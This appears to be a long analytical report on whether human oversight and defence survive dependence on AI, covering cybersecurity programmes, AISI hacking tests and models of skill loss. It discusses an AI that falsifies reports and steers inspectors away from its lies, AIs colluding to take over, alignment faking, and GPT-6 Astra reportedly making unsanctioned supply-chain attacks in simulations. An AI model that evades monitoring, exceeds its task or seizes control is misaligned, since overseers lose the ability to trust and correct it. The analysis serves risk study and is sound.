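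Some of the figures on dependence on AI are produced by AI. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task and a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve a result without understanding it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. There is no sign that the ratings were wrong, but if Claude were hiding something, the company would want someone else to make them.

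Suppose the AI in the freight ministry reports on the stocks at 1,000 depots, and ministers see only its reports. If it lies about 200 depots, an inspector who visits 20 at random has about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one lie. If it lies about only 10, the chance is about 18 per cent. A few people who can count sacks are therefore very good at detecting widespread lying but will often miss occasional lies. If the ministry also lets the AI plan the inspector's trips, the AI can send him only to depots where its figures are true, and he will find no lies.

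The ministers also have to believe the inspector. He comes back with one wrong count, and they compare it with 999 reports that agree with one another. The sensible conclusion is usually that he made a mistake. They will want a second count, which takes days, and they may ask the AI to explain the difference.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that oversight tends to collapse suddenly rather than fade. Everything looks fine in ordinary weeks because the AI makes up for whatever its users no longer understand. When something strange happens, the users have to work out for themselves which assumption failed, and they can't. Lin and colleagues propose a minimum level of understanding that people in charge should keep. Their argument is based on how the work is organised, and nobody has measured where such a collapse would come. But it suggests that an institution can learn little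 from its ordinary results about how it would cope with an AI that was working against it.

### How many skilled people does an institution need?

Even if relying on AI made every analyst worse at spotting false reports, the institution that employs them might not become much worse at it. Suppose 20 analysts read the same false report, and each has a 30 per cent chance of spotting that it is false. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9 per cent. If relying on AI cut each analyst's chance by a fifth, to 24 per cent, the chance that at least one spots it would still be 99.6 per cent.

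Suppose the institution also cuts the readers from 20 to two because AI does most of the reading. Its chance of catching the report drops to 42 per cent. Two readers with their skills intact would have had a 51 per cent chance, so nearly all of the drop comes from having fewer readers. In this respect He and colleagues' figures are more worrying than the drop in the Polish doctors' detection rate, though a software company is very different from an intelligence agency.

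The calculation assumes the analysts make independent mistakes. If they all learned from the same AI what a normal report looks like, they might all miss the same thing, and then 20 of them would be little better than one.

An institution could deliberately keep a few excellent people and let everyone else rely on AI. Bodkin and colleagues propose only that at least one responsible person must understand each important part of a project, and nobody has to understand all of it. There is some evidence that a skilled minority can survive widespread use of AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a programming contest site, between 2018 and 2025. Ordinary users whose practice looked more reliant on AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among people on the rosters of two elite programming competitions. The paper suggests that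 qualifying for these competitions selects people who have learned from AI instead of letting it do the work. Another possible explanation is that very talented people would have improved whatever they did.

An institution that wants to keep a skilled minority has to know who they are, and it cannot tell from the work people do with AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's speed at logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they did afterwards without it. Those who had asked for AI later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, though people chose whether to ask. Fan describes a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions, where supervised test results fell after ChatGPT came out while unsupervised results rose.

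A small group of experts can also do only some of the defenders' work. Three good analysts might notice that an AI is falsifying reports, and they might persuade a minister who already trusts them. They could not check thousands of routes a day or run the railways by timetable, and a few brilliant engineers at headquarters could not have closed all the breakers in Ukraine by themselves. A small group may have no one to spare for training successors, and a misaligned AI trying to avoid detection would have only a few people to keep busy.

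None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts, security staff or government officials, so applying the results to a ministry means assuming that its staff would respond to AI roughly as doctors, students and programmers did. The Pentagon's experience is more relevant and fairly encouraging. Some of the staff who lost access to Claude could still do their searches by hand, though they had presumably learned to do that before they had Claude.

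## Does relying on AI for security weaken or strengthen the defenders?

AI can strengthen a security team and weaken it at the same time. The team in the earlier example could investigate 100 alarms a day by hand, or 5,000 with an AI. Suppose its systems raise 5,000 alarms a day and an intruder sets off three of them. With the AI, the team would investigate all three. If it worked by hand and picked 100 alarms at random, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of investigating at least one of them.

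If the AI itself is the intruder, the team can trust only what it checks by hand. A team that kept all its staff still has a 6 per cent chance. A team that cut its staff until it could check only 20 alarms a day has a chance of about 1 per cent. Real analysts don't pick alarms at random, so they would do better than this. But in the example, the AI makes the team far stronger against everyone else, and the team becomes worse at catching the AI only because managers cut the staff. (The team has also let in one more possible intruder, which it could have avoided by refusing the AI.)

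The best argument for using AI in security is that attackers will use it whether or not defenders do. Defenders who refuse it will weaken themselves, because they will notice fewer attacks and respond more slowly.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Many break-ins exploit mistakes in software. Defenders can prevent them by finding the mistakes first and publishing patches that fix them. To help with this, in April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public for lack of strong enough safeguards against misuse. After a month, most of these partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser.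 A bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, and Anthropic had found another 5,500 in its own scans, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the figures came from only 33 organisations and that developers had so far issued over 9,300 patches.

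Other companies have similar programmes. IBM and Red Hat found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). The companies did not say which libraries were affected, how serious the flaws were or how long the work took.

In some of these programmes, fixing flaws has gone much more slowly than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public list of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November the list had 37,966 entries, and Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck.

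| Where the AI looked | Flaws found | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Java libraries (IBM and Red Hat) | over 400 | over 400 |
| Glasswing partners' software and Anthropic's scans, by October | about 134,500 | over 9,300 |
| Anthropic's open-source list, 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

The first two rows may look so good because the companies announced only flaws they had already fixed. The last row probably looks worse than it should because the list seems to miss some repairs. VulnCheck itself counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed. Still, in the eight weeks before 2 November, the list gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes. Some findings were also wrong or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated another six as low severity. Schneier had complained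 months earlier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic would not release the details.

Anthropic agrees that people are the bottleneck. Someone has to confirm each flaw, report it, write a patch and get users to install it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code went faster. In three weeks, customers of one Anthropic product used AI to patch over 2,100 flaws.

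Fixing only some of the flaws may give little protection. Suppose an attacker finds three flaws at random and needs only one that still works. If defenders have fixed half of all flaws, the chance that at least one of the three works is about 88 per cent. If they have fixed 90 per cent, it is 27 per cent. Defenders do better than this if they fix the worst flaws first, if an attack needs several flaws at once, or if their AI tends to find the same flaws as the attacker's. Anthropic has marked about 1,670 findings as duplicates, which hints at such an overlap. VulnCheck treats these duplicates as a failure of the programme, but they also mean that different searchers find some of the same flaws, so fixing what one finds can stop another from using it.

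A flaw in Linux, which runs a large share of the world's servers, shows how a slow repair can leave people exposed. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), an Anthropic employee reported the flaw, and the company said Claude had written a working program that used it to take full control of certain servers. Linux's developers had published a four-line fix by mid-October, but at the end of the month two of the main suppliers of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable. By then a security researcher had found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and had seen strangers scanning the internet for them. Nobody had yet reported mass attacks.

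An automated search for security flaws can help either defenders or attackers. In October, OpenAI ran one on the core of Linux that reproduced 1,700 flaws and turned 948 of them into working attacks, for about $1.2 million. The attacks require some existing access to the machine, but they would give an intruder complete control of it. OpenAI said it was reporting the flaws and submitting patches. A criminal with the same model and budget could have found the same flaws and kept them secret.

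### How fast AI attackers are improving

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking tasks, measured in the time a human expert needs, that an AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At that rate, the length grows about sixfold in a year, rather than about threefold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

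AISI warns that the estimate is rough. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the test can no longer show where those models would start to fail.

AISI therefore also tests models on simulated company networks. The hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The builders had left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack that began when staff left at 6 p.m. would have finished before midnight. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time it finished a run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for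 these tests, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results do not describe the publicly available versions.

The network also had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further weaknesses in the test, including a mistake in the network's setup that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But they do suggest that a network's built-in defenses alone will hold off attackers for less time than people expected, which makes it more important to have a security team monitoring the network.

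It is still unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considered how AI might change each. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders can design their own networks, observe them, and recover after a breach. Lohn concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. The 2026 results do not settle the question either, because AISI tested attack without active defence and Glasswing measured defence without an attack.

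### When only AIs can restrain an AI

A hacker with an ordinary computer and a defender with an AI is a comfortable match for the defender. If the hacker is itself a very capable AI, people may have no other way to stop it than to use AIs of similar ability. Joe Carlsmith asks what follows if they do. He distinguishes four ways in which AIs could have a decisive strategic advantage over people:

| Type | What it means | How Carlsmith rates the chance of avoiding it |
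|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI would succeed alone if it tried | Possible, and worth working for |
| Coordination | A group of AIs would succeed if they worked together, and they are able to | Harder |
| Short-term correlation | AIs would succeed if enough of them sought power at about the same time, even without working together | Harder still |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but their attempts could be spread over a long period | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to correct each attempt |

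Once AIs have any of these advantages, people's safety depends on what the AIs want, since the AIs' limited abilities no longer protect anyone.

Carlsmith starts from the premise that developers will eventually build an AI so capable that only other powerful AIs can keep it from having a unilateral advantage. His examples are a superintelligent hacker that only a superintelligent security system could stop, an assistant whose work only another AI could check, and an AI-run army that only a similar army could resist. If people use other AIs to restrain this AI, it can no longer win alone. But if all these AIs worked together, the people opposing them would be too weak to stop them.

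Suppose people have 60 units of strength without AI, and each of four AIs has 70. One AI fighting only the people would win by 70 to 60, but it would lose by 70 to 270 if the other three AIs supported the people. Two AIs would still lose, by 140 to 200, but three would win by 210 to 130. Relying on AI for protection makes each AI less dangerous alone, but leaves people unable to survive if three of them change sides.

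People's own response capacity still matters in a world of powerful AIs. In the same example, if people had 150 units of strength without AI, three AIs would lose by 210 to 220, and all four would have to turn on people to win. The premise is also about how an AI compares with what people can do unaided. Carlsmith expects it to become true because AI improves, but it could become true sooner if people forget how to restrain even a fairly modest AI by themselves.

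AIs that could win together do not necessarily have a coordination advantage, because they may have no private way to communicate or no reason to trust one another.

Even if the AIs cannot coordinate, they could still defeat people by seizing power at about the same time, as in Christiano's correlated automation failure. People may have dealt with an AI that escapes from its developer in January before another escapes in July, but they would have to deal with both at once if the two escaped in the same week.

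Carlsmith thinks his premise is likely to come true if AI development continues unchecked, but he lists several ways it might not. The protection could come from AI systems that do not pursue goals of their own, or from ordinary tools whose behaviour people can verify. People, perhaps with enhanced abilities, could do some of the work. Defence might also turn out to be much easier than attack. If the premise does come true, people could still try to keep AIs from being able to coordinate. He considers this an important defence against AIs somewhat more capable than people, but hard to maintain against AIs that are far more capable.

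### Who controls the protection

Carlsmith's argument is about misaligned AI, but people who need AI for protection also depend on whoever supplies it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, argued this in 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from others who have it, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. People may need it to patch software quickly enough, detect fraud too subtle for human auditors, filter propaganda, and stop assassins who use drones. Eventually, every country's military would depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI.

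She thinks this would be extremely precarious. Developers will probably train these AIs in similar ways, so the systems running the American and Chinese militaries could both be misaligned. The AIs might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different aims.

Cotra argues that the situation would be precarious even if every AI were aligned with its developer. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another. If AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a gap in ability so large that no other AI could defend against the leader's. People might be "forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The police and the army would then depend on one company, which could train its AI to obey its chief executive, or keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

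This depends on AI research speeding up greatly, which may not happen. But companies already decide who gets the strongest defensive AI. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic divided access to its models' advanced security abilities into three tiers in October 2026. The lowest tier is for analysing attacks and flaws, the middle one adds authorised test attacks, and the highest allows tests on systems such as power grids and interbank payments. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest tier. A grid operator in another country that wanted to test its own defences this way would need an American company's approval, after a review involving the US government.

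A user's access tier makes a large difference to what the same model will do. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 try ten simulated attack tasks five times each. With ordinary access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the start. They blocked 46 in the lowest tier and none in the middle tier, where the model completed 34. Many defenders never need to carry out attacks, and anyone can still use the ordinary models to review code and fix known problems. The restrictions also have a good purpose, since criminals could use the same abilities. But if a supplier can reduce a protection by changing a setting, the people who rely on it are less able to respond than its performance suggests.

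Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level so that none has a monopoly on protection, but she points out that a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in two rules, and an outside body would have to check that companies followed both. The first would require companies to sell access to any model they use internally. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to make it hard for anyone inside to secretly train the models to do otherwise.

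The rule about selling access would spread protection more widely, but in April 2026 it would also have required Anthropic to offer Mythos Preview to everyone, including attackers, while most of the flaws the model could find were still unpatched.

### Two safeguards with the same flaw

An organisation that uses one AI to check another loses protection if the two tend to fail together. Suppose each safeguard misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, the second misses 10 per cent of what the first missed, so 1 per cent of dangerous actions get past both, whereas if their failures are fully correlated, 10 per cent get past both and the second adds no protection.

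Most real pairs are probably in between. Suppose each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time, a shared flaw defeats both 5 per cent of the time, and their other failures are independent. Together they fail about 5.3 per cent of the time. Adding eight more safeguards with the same flaw would only reduce this to 5 per cent. The organisation would do better to replace the second safeguard with one that failed 20 per cent of the time but did not share the flaw. The pair would then fail only 2 per cent of the time.

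These figures are also based on the assumption that danger arrives at random. A misaligned AI could wait until it expected both safeguards to fail, so people would be less safe than a low average failure rate suggests.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make an AI pursue the aims they intend. If ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 10 per cent if they are perfectly correlated. The paper compares seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.

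They found that the cheapest techniques share almost all of these weaknesses. In one, people rate an AI's answers, and developers train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Another uses an AI to give the ratings, and a third uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable AI. All three adjust a model at the end of the same standard training process and depend on good work being easier to recognise than to produce. If that assumption is wrong, using all three may give a developer little more protection than using one.

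Techniques with different weaknesses exist, but some would be a heavy burden on the companies that used them. Dung and Mai expect that an AI built only to explain and predict, with no goals of its own, would be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company that adopted it would risk falling behind. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try it. They also see promise in combining two techniques that would each be a moderate burden. In the first, two AIs argue against each other before a human judge. In the second, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that represent ideas such as honesty. They think each technique covers most of the other's weaknesses, but nobody has shown that the debates work in practice or that the two techniques can be combined with standard training.

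Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about when each technique might fail but did not measure how often it does. They also left out methods that limit the harm an AI can do after training. These methods may fail under different conditions, which would make them especially useful as an extra layer of defense.

Their analysis gives a reason to expect shared flaws even in AIs from different companies, such as the models the Pentagon bought to replace Claude. If the companies used the same kinds of training, all their models may have learned to behave well only while being tested. A human inspector who counts sacks at a depot may be slower and make more mistakes than a second AI, but he would not have a flaw caused by that training.

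### What remains without the AI

Some of the security work that AI does adds to the defenders' ability to respond even after the AI is gone. The four-line repair to Linux will keep working if Anthropic switches Claude off, and a programmer who distrusts Claude can read the whole repair. Fixing software flaws makes takeover harder for any AI, including the one that found the flaws.

An AI that watches a network all night provides a different kind of help, because its protection stops when somebody disconnects the AI. It is still useful against criminals and other AIs, but defenders cannot assume that it will stay within its instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated security tests with some safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers outside its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Constantin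 (2026) puts the rate at 29.2% in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

The speed of attacks may push defenders to depend on AI instead of making lasting repairs. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, but volunteers and companies have been taking about two weeks to patch the serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds. The easiest way to close that gap is to let AI write, approve and install the patches. This would probably stop many human hackers, but it would also let AI change much of the world's important software faster than anyone could read the changes, and the repairs would be only as trustworthy as the AI that made them. Haigh's other advice, such as keeping tested backups and practising how to isolate a system, works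 whether or not the AI can be trusted.

AI security tools strengthen defenders' ability to respond when they make repairs that people can check, or when they work alongside staff who could still do the essential work themselves. But a power company that replaces its night shift with one AI to watch the network and another to watch the first still has to trust that at least one of them is aligned. If both were trained in the same way, using two may be hardly safer than using one.

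## Can a lost ability to respond be rebuilt?

A power company that has replaced its night shift with AI can try to hire people again. If it succeeds before any AI exploits the gap, the gap does no lasting harm. But it might fail for different reasons. Everyone who could run the network by hand may have died and the manuals may be lost, so the ability is gone for good. Retired engineers may be able to train a new shift in a year, but the company needs one tonight. Or the company may know how to restore the night shift but decide every year that it isn't worth the wages.

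The company is equally helpless in an emergency in each case, but how hard it is to restore the ability beforehand varies a lot. If it can call on retired engineers, it only has to start early enough. If it refuses to pay, it could change its mind, or a regulator could force it to. Losing the manuals is much worse, but even then engineers could probably work out the network again from scratch. So the claim that a society can lose an ability permanently needs strong evidence.

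### Two equations for losing a skill

Park and colleagues come close to that claim. In March 2026 they published a model that drew on the tests of airline pilots, and they concluded that a society that hands a skill to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain the skill.

The model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human capability, where 1 is full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes at this rate:

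dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part of the equation before the minus sign describes learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do, so they learn less as D rises. They learn faster once they know something, until there is little left to learn. α sets the overall speed of learning. The small number ε, usually 0.01, represents schools and training, and lets people with no skill begin to learn. The rest of the equation describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more, at a rate set by β.

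For example, at the paper's baseline values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, someone with a capability of 0.5 who delegates half of their tasks learns 0.0064 per time step and forgets 0.0075, so their capability slowly falls. If they delegate 40 per cent, they learn 0.0077 and forget 0.0060, so their capability rises.

Delegation changes at this rate:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they react. D̄ is the average amount people delegate, and δ is the strength of the pressure to do what others do. In this equation, this pressure always increases delegation, even if almost everyone else works without AI.

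The model has two stable states, which people return to after a small disturbance. In one, they keep all their capability and delegate nothing. In the other, they delegate everything and have no skill left. The independent state is stable only while K is below 1. The dependent state is stable however weak the AI is, because people with no skill perform worse than even a poor AI.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation, and ran the simulation 50 times for each level of AI capability.

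| AI capability (K) | Human capability at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The fall is steepest near K = 0.85, where a 0.01 improvement in the AI lowers people's capability by about 0.12. Park and colleagues call this the critical threshold. It stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other numbers in the model.

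But the equations tip at K = 1, not 0.85. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random events that push some people into dependence early. The starting point also matters, because the simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and already delegate a tenth of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is better than they are from the first step. With the baseline values, the equations take people from that start into dependence at K = 0.85 even without random events. In the paper's supplementary material, people who start at 0.95 and delegate only 2 per cent of their tasks keep nearly all their capability until K reaches 1. So 0.85 is the threshold for people who start out fairly dependent, and people with more skill could safely use a better AI.

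The paper's best-known policy claim comes from the same kind of simulation. With K at 0.90, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability. They also write that it preserves the majority of human capability, but 0.305 is less than a third of full competence. If the model is right, one day a week without AI helps a good deal but still leaves people without most of their skill. Even requiring 40 per cent raised final capability to only 0.528.

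### How long recovery takes in the model

Park and colleagues model the removal of AI by setting D to zero. Everyone immediately does every task themselves and nobody forgets anything, so the capability equation becomes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

The time people need to get from no capability to one half is then:

t = (1/α) ∫ dH / [(H + ε)(1 − H)], with H running from 0 to ½

= 1/[α(1 + ε)] × ln[(½ + ε)/(½ε)]

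With ε = 0.01, the logarithm is ln 102, or about 4.62, and dividing by 1.01 gives t ≈ 4.6/α. The paper instead gives a timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α, which is about 22 times as long. For α = 0.05, the equation gives 92 steps, while the paper's supplement gives about 2,000.

The larger figure would be correct only if people kept learning at their initial speed. People with no skill learn slowly at first, and getting from 0 to 0.1 takes more than half of the 92 steps. After that they learn much faster because they have some skill to build on. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same ε, which almost exactly matches the equation's result for people who start at 0.01 and recover to one half.

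Whether 92 steps is a long time depends on the length of a step. The rate α must be defined over a unit of time, such as a week or a year, and the paper uses three different values of α.

| Where the value is used | α | Time from zero to one half |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the simulations | 0.05 per step | 92 steps of no stated length |
| Fits to doctors and pilots | 1.0 per week or per month | 4.6 weeks or 4.6 months |
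| Fit to national maths scores | 0.013, presumably per year | about 350 years |

A doctor could not plausibly go from no skill to half of full competence in under five weeks. Park and colleagues fixed α at 1.0 for convenience and did not measure it. Their recovery time of "centuries" is possible only with the α value from the maths scores, but the forgetting rate in that fit is 0.004 a year, so people would lose only about 4 per cent of their capability in a decade of complete delegation. At the rate fitted to doctors, people would lose nearly all of it in a decade, but the matching recovery takes weeks. No single fit in the paper gives both a collapse within a decade and a recovery that takes centuries.

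Ordinary schooling suggests a more realistic value of α. Children start with almost no maths, and the average 15-year-old in 2022 was at 0.60 on the paper's scale. Reaching that level in ten years requires an α of about 0.5 a year. At that rate, people would go from nothing to one half on the scale in about nine years. This assumes they have teachers and textbooks. A society that had lost those too would take longer. The equation also leaves out the harm done while beginners practise on a real power grid.

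The model does contain a trap, but only while the AI is available. Suppose people with no skill try to relearn it while K is 0.9, and still delegate 1 per cent of their tasks. The AI is so much better than they are that, with the baseline values, they would be delegating half of their tasks again within about ten steps, long before the 92 steps they need to relearn it. In the model, they can relearn the skill if they cannot delegate to the AI.

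### School scores and AI benchmarks

The maths scores come from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The average OECD score fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues took 102 scores from 15 countries and used each country's level of internet adoption as its D. Their three-parameter model accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the scores. Two rival models fitted slightly better but needed 16 and 30 parameters.

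This evidence is weaker than it looks. A student who watches maths lessons online counts as delegating just as much as one who gets a machine to do the homework. The equation also needs a starting score for each country, so the count of three parameters probably leaves out 15 numbers that the rival models had to include. Countries differ from one another much more than each changes over time, so a model that took those starting scores and predicted no change would probably fit quite well too.

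The 2025 round of PISA, which is newer, allows a rough check. Qazinform's *PISA 2025* reports that the OECD average for maths fell by 9 points in three years, to 463. At the fitted forgetting rate, it would have fallen by only about 6 points even if students had delegated everything. The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* reports that maths scores fell by 22 points in OECD countries between 2015 and 2025 and by 8 points elsewhere, which fits the idea that more connected countries lose more. But science scores barely changed between 2022 and 2025, even though 46 per cent of OECD students were using AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

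School policy may matter more. In *A first look at PISA 2025* (2026), the teacher and blogger Greg Ashman points out that England's results have roughly held since 2022 while Scotland's and Wales's have kept falling in reading and maths. He credits England's more traditional teaching. Whether or not he is right, internet access in the three countries is surely too similar to explain the difference.

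Even a perfect fit would not show that a threshold exists, because the scores fall by only about 6 per cent over two decades, which is nowhere near a collapse. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of decay but not the two stable states or the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

They are less cautious about where current AI stands. To estimate K, they divided an AI's scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, by those of human experts, capped each result at 1 and took the average. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57, GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025. GPT-4 therefore crossed the threshold by 0.01. Researchers dispute its bar exam result, however, and a lower estimate of that result puts GPT-4 at 0.83, just below the threshold.

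Small differences like that hardly matter, because exam scores are a poor measure of how much work people can hand over. GPT-4 scored the full 1.00 on the medical exam, but doctors cannot delegate most of their work to it, because it cannot examine a patient or run a ward. Yet in the equations, a score of 1 makes the independent state unstable, which implies that doctors have been moving toward complete dependence since 2023. Nobody can check the timing of that prediction, because it is unknown how long the model's 200 steps are meant to last.

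### When nobody will pay

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) focuses on people who could relearn a skill but don't because the AI is there. Sahoo imagines a government that relies on very advanced AI and keeps moving money and staff to whichever crisis is most visible. Experts in long-term risks get reassigned to emergencies or leave. Eventually the government reaches what he calls the reversibility threshold, beyond which normal institutional processes can no longer rebuild the lost capacity. Rebuilding would still be physically possible, but it would need a large investment over many years, and a sensible finance ministry would always refuse to fund it because the AI already does the work better and more cheaply.

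For example, suppose a night shift would cost the power company $2 million a year. The company thinks the AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing badly, which would cost the company $50 million and its customers another $400 million. On average, a night shift would save the company $500,000 a year, so it doesn't pay for one. It would save the company and its customers a combined $4.5 million a year, so a regulator should require it. In Sahoo's account, though, the regulator has lost its own experts and no longer knows what to require.

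He also describes the decline with an equation:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − α if the capacity goes unused)

C is people's capacity to challenge and change the AI's decisions, and D is the share of decisions they leave to it. α and δ have different meanings here than in the previous model. Sahoo sets δ at 8 per cent a year and α at 9 per cent, based on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and lost skills. A government that delegates everything therefore loses 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, and half of it in under four years. If delegation is only partial, he puts the threshold at 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 years under other assumptions.

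A threshold appears under every set of numbers he tried, which he takes as a sign of robustness. But the equation has no term for hiring or training anyone, so capacity can only fall or stay the same. It therefore cannot show that rebuilding fails.

His historical evidence is US federal spending on what he classes as prevention, such as planning and preparedness. He reports that, adjusted for inflation, it fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never returned to its old level, even though the economy had recovered by about 2013. He also writes that prevention fell from about 86 to about 52 per cent of all federal spending. That cannot be right, because $150 billion is 86 per cent of about $174 billion, and the federal government spends trillions. He may have meant prevention's share of prevention and crisis spending combined. The fall in dollars may still be real. If so,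 it shows that a rich government can leave something unrestored for a decade and a half, but not that the government was unable to restore it, and AI had nothing to do with most of the fall.

The threshold is still a useful idea, because Park and colleagues' equations lead to the same conclusion once their arithmetic is corrected. People could regain the skill but have little reason to try while the AI works. This barrier is weaker than impossibility, since a frightening incident, a new law or a change of government can alter what people will pay for. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paid for changes to its monitoring that it had not thought urgent two months earlier.

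### When recovery takes longer than the emergency

Even people who are willing to take work back from an AI may need longer than they have. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, call the difficulty of doing so the re-entry barrier. They distinguish a person's readiness to make decisions, which can return within minutes or hours, from the underlying skill, which takes weeks or years of practice. An operator who has spent the evening watching a screen can soon be alert enough to make decisions, but if she has not run the network by hand for five years, she will also need practice to do it again.

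Margondai and colleagues accept a finding that goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, that people relearn things much faster than they first learned them. This is another reason to doubt the pessimism of Park and colleagues, in whose equation an expert who has slipped to 0.05 recovers no faster than a beginner who has just reached it. Margondai and colleagues claim only that "recovery requires time that the moment of re-entry does not grant", since in aviation, medicine, or a military unit that has lost its communications, the delay is itself the failure.

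This argument doesn't depend on a threshold or on centuries of decline. If operators need three weeks to get their skills back and an AI needs 20 days to entrench itself, the operators will be ready a day too late. Fast relearning also helps only people who once had the skill. If the old night shift has retired and the company has to train newcomers, they will have to learn it from scratch.

Margondai and colleagues also make the bolder claim that people keep most of their skill up to some critical amount of delegation, then lose it sharply. They have no data for this, but they propose following people who work with and without AI over a long period and regularly testing them without it. A steady decline would refute the claim. The researchers would have to track each person's scores, because averages can hide a sharp drop. If one person in a group of ten suddenly lost the skill each month,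 the group's average would fall steadily, by a tenth of its starting level a month.

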